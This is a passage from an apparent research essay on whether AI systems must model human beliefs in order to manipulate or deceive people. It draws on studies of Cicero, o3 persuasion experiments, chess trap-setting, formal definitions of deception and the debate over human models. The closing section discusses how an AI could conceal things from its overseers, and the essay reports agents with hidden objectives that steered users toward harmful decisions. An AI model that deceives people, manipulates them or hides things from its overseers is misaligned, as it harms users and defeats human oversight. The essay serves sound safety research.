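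This is what one would expect if inferring roles mainly helps players detect deception. Werewolves already know who the werewolves are, as *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) points out, so knowing who holds the villagers' special roles would help them more. That study gives agents a written list of role estimates. It leaves for future work a test with shuffled estimates, which would show whether agents benefit from the list's content or just from having a list in the prompt.

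None of these estimates describes what another player believes. A deceiver, like the Chameleon, would want to know whom the others suspect. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) comes closer to this by measuring how an accusation changes observers' beliefs about both the accuser and the accused. But it measures the observers' own beliefs, which the accuser might not be able to predict.

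*Triadic Werewolf* (2026) makes such predictions more important by adding a Jester, who wins by getting voted out. Anyone who sees the Jester behave suspiciously has to consider whether that player wants to look guilty. The language models playing werewolves often failed at this reasoning. The best predictor of a Jester's victory was whether the werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day, with a correlation of 0.59 over 60 games. Part of that correlation is automatic, since each of those votes helps eliminate the Jester.

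*The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), by contrast, trains a model to persuade without any variable for beliefs. Training rewards statements that make the next player more likely to give a desired reply, as estimated by a fixed language model. Like Cicero's message filter, the method only needs to predict how people will respond to what is said.

### Persuading with and without knowledge of the listener

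The most direct test of whether knowing someone's beliefs helps persuade them comes from outside these games. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, asked people and OpenAI's o3 to talk a listener into choosing one of three policies. The persuader knew all the effects of each policy, but the listener knew only some. Revealing the right two facts would make the listener choose the persuader's policy, but revealing everything would make the listener choose a different one. In some games, the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, while in others the persuader had to ask.

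| Listener | Listener's knowledge and values | o3 succeeded | People succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |

The bot responded only to relevant facts, so the persuader had to find out what it knew and valued. Revealing facts at random would succeed at most about 10 percent of the time, and o3 did no better than that. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. Yet it persuaded human listeners about half the time, and showing it what they knew and valued did not significantly improve its success rate. In a third experiment, where the listeners had their own opinions, o3 again did better than human persuaders.

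Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without the kind of planning that the bot required, for instance through rhetoric. The evidence is good, but people, unlike the bot, may mention what they care about without being asked, so o3 may have used the kind of information it had failed to seek from the bot. Also, only 43 games between o3 and a person with hidden values remained after the researchers excluded many listeners who did not follow their assigned values at the start. Newer models may be better at asking listeners what they value.

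In Diplomacy, Cicero could mislead people by using forecasts of how a message would change their orders and a record of which messages each player had seen. That record gave it a rough representation of what a deceived player could expect, which is slightly more than a model of choices. It did not need to know why a player would leave a coast undefended. England might do so because it trusts France or because it needs its fleet elsewhere, and a reassuring message would matter only in the first case. A program that could tell these cases apart might choose better lies, but nobody has yet added a variable for a player's reasons to Cicero and measured whether it then persuades more people.

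## Which kind of model matters for manipulation

Whether a program must represent a person's mind to manipulate them depends partly on how manipulation is defined. Several current definitions would apply to a program that only predicts the person's choices, while others seem to require that it predict what the person will believe.

### Four features of manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues review existing definitions and find that they draw on four features:

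- incentive: influencing people would increase the reward that the system receives in training;
- intent: the system behaves as though it reasons or plans about how the influence serves an objective;
- covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer;
- harm: the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition of manipulation, because every feature causes problems. A system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little training. If the definition doesn't require intent, a system that tried one harmful action at random while exploring would count as manipulative. Judging harm requires a comparison with how the person would have changed anyway, and people disagree about which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is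 probably necessary. When someone knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if the person doesn't.

Manipulation can be covert in its method or its objective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires a hidden objective, which would exclude a chess trap, because everyone who plays Leela knows that it plays to win. The trap itself is hidden in a sense, so Carroll and colleagues might still count it as covert. The bandit experiment is more clearly covert, because people couldn't see where the adversary had placed the rewards, and nothing in the task revealed which square was the target.

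Covertness and harm are facts about the person, so neither requires the system to represent anything, and neither does an incentive. Researchers often look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from a system's actions to the things they affect and on to its reward. If a path to the reward runs through a person's behaviour, the system has an incentive to change that behaviour. For example, a recommender system rewarded for engagement over many sessions has an incentive to make its users easier to engage. The path can run through what users click without including any variable for what they believe.

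Intent is more demanding. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition by their coauthor Henry Ashton that draws on criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A human-move predictor can supply the foresight when the result is a move, such as White's queen going to d2. But if the result is that White believes the queen is safe there, the system would have to foresee that belief and be able to observe it, and no chess program can observe a belief directly.

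### Deception without a model of belief

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. On the usual philosophical account, to deceive people is to intentionally give them a false belief that one does not hold oneself. This seems to require some representation of their beliefs, but a formal definition that Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023 does not. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund explain in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), a signaller S deceives a target T about a claim if:

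1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the claim, and it is false;
3. S does not believe the claim.

These definitions base both belief and intention on behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false. It intends an outcome if it would have accepted a different policy if that outcome had been guaranteed.

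In their example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak S. S gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. If S always defends, T learns nothing from seeing a defence and does best not to attack, which is the right choice 90 percent of the time. In that case, T attacks only if S retreats.

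| What a weak S does | T's response | Points for S |
|---|---|---|
| Defends | No attack | 2 |
| Retreats | Attack | 1 |
| Retreats, if T were certain not to attack | No attack | 3 |

A weak S therefore defends to prevent the attack, since it would retreat if no attack were coming. T holds back, as it would if it had seen that S was strong. This meets all three conditions, although S only needs to know how T responds to each action. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, apply the definition to algorithms in general and note that it avoids any claim about theory of mind in AI systems.

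Read literally, the definition also covers cases many people would not call deception. Suppose a program playing Black makes a slightly inferior move because it predicts a player rated 1100 will reply with the queen to d2 and allow a fork. The program would have chosen a sounder move if White were going to make the mistake anyway, so it intends the mistake. White acts as though the queen were safe on d2, and the program does not. All three conditions hold, but the program exploited a blind spot White already had and may not have caused the false belief. Park and colleagues would exclude this case because their definition requires the system to create the false belief.

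Under either definition, a program that models only people's choices can deceive someone. If deception were defined as requiring the deceiver to aim at the belief itself, a model of minds would be necessary by definition, but that would not settle what a program can do to people with each kind of model.

### The dispute over human models

Some AI safety researchers worry about any accurate model of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for more work on advanced AI that works without human models. They count models of behaviour as well as models of thought. One of their examples, a network that accurately predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome, is a case of action prediction.

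One of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons is that a system's work is harder to check if the system has a model of people. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a city, and reviewers approve of the design. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good probably is good, but if it has one, the design may look good because the system has learned what reviewers approve of. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material.

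They also worry about mistakes in building the system, because "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A psychological model could help a faulty system work out which loopholes its overseers might miss, or how they would respond to different behaviour.

A sceptical reply in the comments imagines a data scientist who uses a simple regression to help detectives by predicting which crimes the police will solve. Nobody would object that the regression is too close to a system that tries to commit the perfect crime. The example is a good answer to the idea that prediction turns into manipulation by itself. It is less convincing for a system that already has goals and can act on them, because a list of crimes that the police rarely solve would be very useful to a criminal.

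In a later conversation, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Garrabrant clarified that by "close" he mainly had oversight in mind, not a system that spontaneously starts to manipulate people. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of serious effort, researchers might be able to tell whether a very advanced system was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to manipulate them or to do its job. Chess networks show a small version of this difficulty. Researchers can read forks and ratings from the activations, but they have not established whether any human-move predictor represents what a player has overlooked.

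Rohin Shah of DeepMind was more optimistic about oversight. He thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, so a system for physics needs to do this much less than one for sales. But safety researchers often want to judge how a system reasons as well as what it produces, and such feedback teaches the system about the people who give it, so avoiding human models would mean giving up much of this oversight. Shah also doubted that a very capable system would stay ignorant of people, because one with goals of its own could start learning about them as soon as that became useful. Still, he agreed that developers should favour tasks such as physics over tasks such as marketing.

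Garrabrant gave a Go program as an example of a system that does not model humans. AlphaZero fits this description, unlike a network that predicts human moves. However, Leela gained from freezing the opponent's replies, a method that needs no human games. This suggests that a program may get a rough idea of how weaker players go wrong from the game itself, so keeping human data out of a system gives only limited protection against manipulation.

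*Behaviorist genie*, an older proposal on Arbital, describes an AI system that may model minds only in limited, pre-approved ways, partly to stop it from manipulating its programmers. According to a reply on the same page, developers are unlikely to accept such a loss of usefulness, and if a system becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people, something is probably deeply wrong with it already. Another problem is that models of behaviour were enough to influence people in the steering experiments, so a restriction that left accurate behavioural models alone would not have prevented any of those results.

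### A model, an objective and a channel

A manipulator needs a model of the person, an objective that changing the person's behaviour would serve, and a way to influence them. A human-move predictor has only the model. It trains on games that are already over, so its outputs can't change the moves it is trying to predict. In a causal influence diagram, no path would run from its output through a person's behaviour to its reward.

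This could change if people saw the forecasts. Suppose a chess site showed predicted moves as hints and retrained the network on the resulting games. Forecasts that people copied would come true, so the versions with the most persuasive hints would score best, and the developers would tend to keep them. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning might push recommender systems towards long-term influence in a similar way, even if each round rewards only short-term results.

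A predictor can also influence people when it plays. If Maia plays its predicted moves against someone, it will probably set some traps, because people set traps. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about language models, which can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet. A system that imitates people in this way needs no objective of its own to manipulate someone, but it also has no particular reason to choose the tactic that would work best on that person.

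In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) imagine a system that forecasts what a set of cameras will show. By itself, the system makes each forecast as accurate as it can and is not aimed at making later ones easier. But a planner that uses the forecasts to pick whichever action leads to the most happy people on camera may pick one that only makes people look happy. The forecasts can be perfectly accurate with or without the planner, so the danger comes from how the planner uses them.

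Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built planners that use Maia as a simulator. In one of their chess variants, each side consists of a strong engine and the Maia network for players rated 1100, and a coin flip before every move decides which of the two plays. Their most successful planner in this variant averages over the four possible results of the next two coin flips:

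$$m^*=\arg\max_m\ \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s\in\{00,01,10,11\}} w(m,s)$$

Here $w(m,s)$ is the chance of winning after move $m$ if the coins land as in $s$, with Maia or a strong engine simulating each next move. This planner scored 66.5 percent when paired with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia, but only 14 percent against Leela in normal chess.

Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each engine "tricked" the opposing Maia into larger mistakes. The effect was 1.38 percentage points of winning probability for the planner and −0.27 for Leela. The planner also helped its own weak partner more than Leela did. The same model of a weak player therefore served both to induce mistakes by an opponent and to help a partner. The planner had an unusual advantage, though, because its opponents were Maia networks rather than people, and its simulator matched them exactly.

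A planner playing against people depends on accurate forecasts of their mistakes. Kumar S reports that Otter's top-ranked move is usually sensible even where the player blundered, and attributes this to the rarity of blunders in the training data. This matters less for a planner that uses the probabilities of all the moves, not just the top-ranked one. A more serious problem is that a planner searches for positions where the predicted chance of a mistake is unusually high, and in some of these the predictor will be wrong.

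Developers can also leave the model in place but train the system so that its influence does not count toward its objective. Sahbane and colleagues trained the signaller in their game as though its action could not affect the target's decision. The signaller then retreated when weak, so it no longer deceived the target. In a second game, however, the signaller could earn points only by influencing the target's bet, so the same method gave it nothing to learn. A different method, which checks each new policy for deception before accepting it, removed the deception and kept the honest influence in both games. It must start from a safe policy, and it checks every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

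### When a model of choices is enough

In familiar situations, a program with an objective and a channel may gain nothing from modeling a person's mental state in addition to their choices. To plan, it needs the probability of each reply to each action it could take. A policy that takes the history as input can match those probabilities exactly without a variable for what the person has noticed, as in the earlier example of awareness and style. Two planners with the same probabilities and objective will therefore set the same trap, even if only one of them models the person's mental state.

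This argument assumes that the records show how people respond to the actions the program is evaluating. The table compares situations by how realistic that assumption is.

| Situation | Model of choices | Model of mental states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices with quick feedback | Enough to steer people | May make learning easier | Experiments with people |
| One meeting with each person, in a common situation | Probably enough, using data from other people | Helps most if the person responds only to relevant facts | Persuasion experiments |
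| A kind of influence missing from the records | No reliable basis for a forecast | Should help if the model is right | Mostly conjecture |
| Planting a particular false belief | Enough if only the next choice matters | Should help if the belief has to last | Cicero's games, but no controlled comparison |
| Hiding something from an overseer | Needs many examples of detection | Should help if examples are few | Conjecture |

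The bandit task, the trust game and odds chess support the first row. The Overcooked experiment suggests that a separate variable for the partner can make learning easier, whether or not it matches anything in the partner's mind.

A program that interacts with each person only once may still get plenty of feedback. Someone who sends the same fraudulent email to a million people soon learns which wording works, without knowing anything about the recipients. Having a single interaction with each person is a real obstacle only if the situation is unusual or the right approach depends on the individual.

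Moore and colleagues designed their persuasion game so that success depends on the individual listener. They distinguish "associative" theory of mind, which links cues to likely behaviour, from "causal" theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes that a persuader can change. They argue that o3 relied on associations, although they acknowledge that its failure to persuade the rational bot could also reflect weak planning over several steps. To see how o3 had succeeded with people, they worked out what the bot would have chosen after the same conversations. In games where o3 had to discover the listener's knowledge and values, the conversations that persuaded about half of the people would have persuaded the bot only 2 percent of the time. Conversations with human persuaders would also have persuaded the bot 2 percent of the time.

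Human persuaders also asked about knowledge and values only 1.6 times per game with a human listener, compared with 6.1 times with the bot. So people mostly didn't plan around the listener's mental state either, though they evidently can when they have to. Moore and colleagues suggest that such planning would matter more with listeners who think carefully about the arguments, but they have not tested this.

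Information about the listener sometimes helped o3 a great deal, as it had with the bot. In the experiment where people had their own opinions, it raised o3's success rate from 43 to 94 percent, but that comparison included only 41 games, and the difference is not significant under a looser rule for excluding listeners.

Successful persuasion is not necessarily manipulation. In the experiment with assigned values, listeners almost never chose a policy that was worse for them than the bot's choice would have been, and 19 percent of the time they chose a better one. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a more worrying result from Sabour and colleagues, whose conversational agents had hidden objectives and steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. This shows that agents can steer users in this way, but it doesn't show what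 the agents represented about the users.

### Where beliefs should matter more

A model of awareness has an advantage when the influence is missing from the records, like the warning about the knight fork. But a variable for belief doesn't guarantee a good forecast, as the network for simulated pedestrians showed. The advantage may also be smaller for language models, because their training text contains so many warnings, lies and promises that few kinds of verbal influence are entirely new to them.

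The best argument for representing a false belief is that one belief affects many later decisions. If England trusts France, it may leave its coast open, share its plans and turn down an alliance with Germany. A program that represents this trust can forecast all three decisions from one estimate and revise them together if England becomes suspicious. A program that only forecasts choices has to learn each consequence separately. With enough data it could do equally well, so the advantage should be greatest when data are scarce or the deception has to keep working when circumstances change. No experiment has yet compared two programs that differ only in whether they represent beliefs.

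A program learning to conceal things from its overseers would probably have little data to learn from. A program can lose thousands of chess games and learn from each one, but it can't practise on its overseers in the same way if they shut it down the first time they catch it. It would have to work out in advance what they know and what would make them suspicious. A simple record of who has seen what, like Cicero's, might be enough for much of this, but it would fail when overseers infer something they haven't seen, for example by noticing that a log file is missing.
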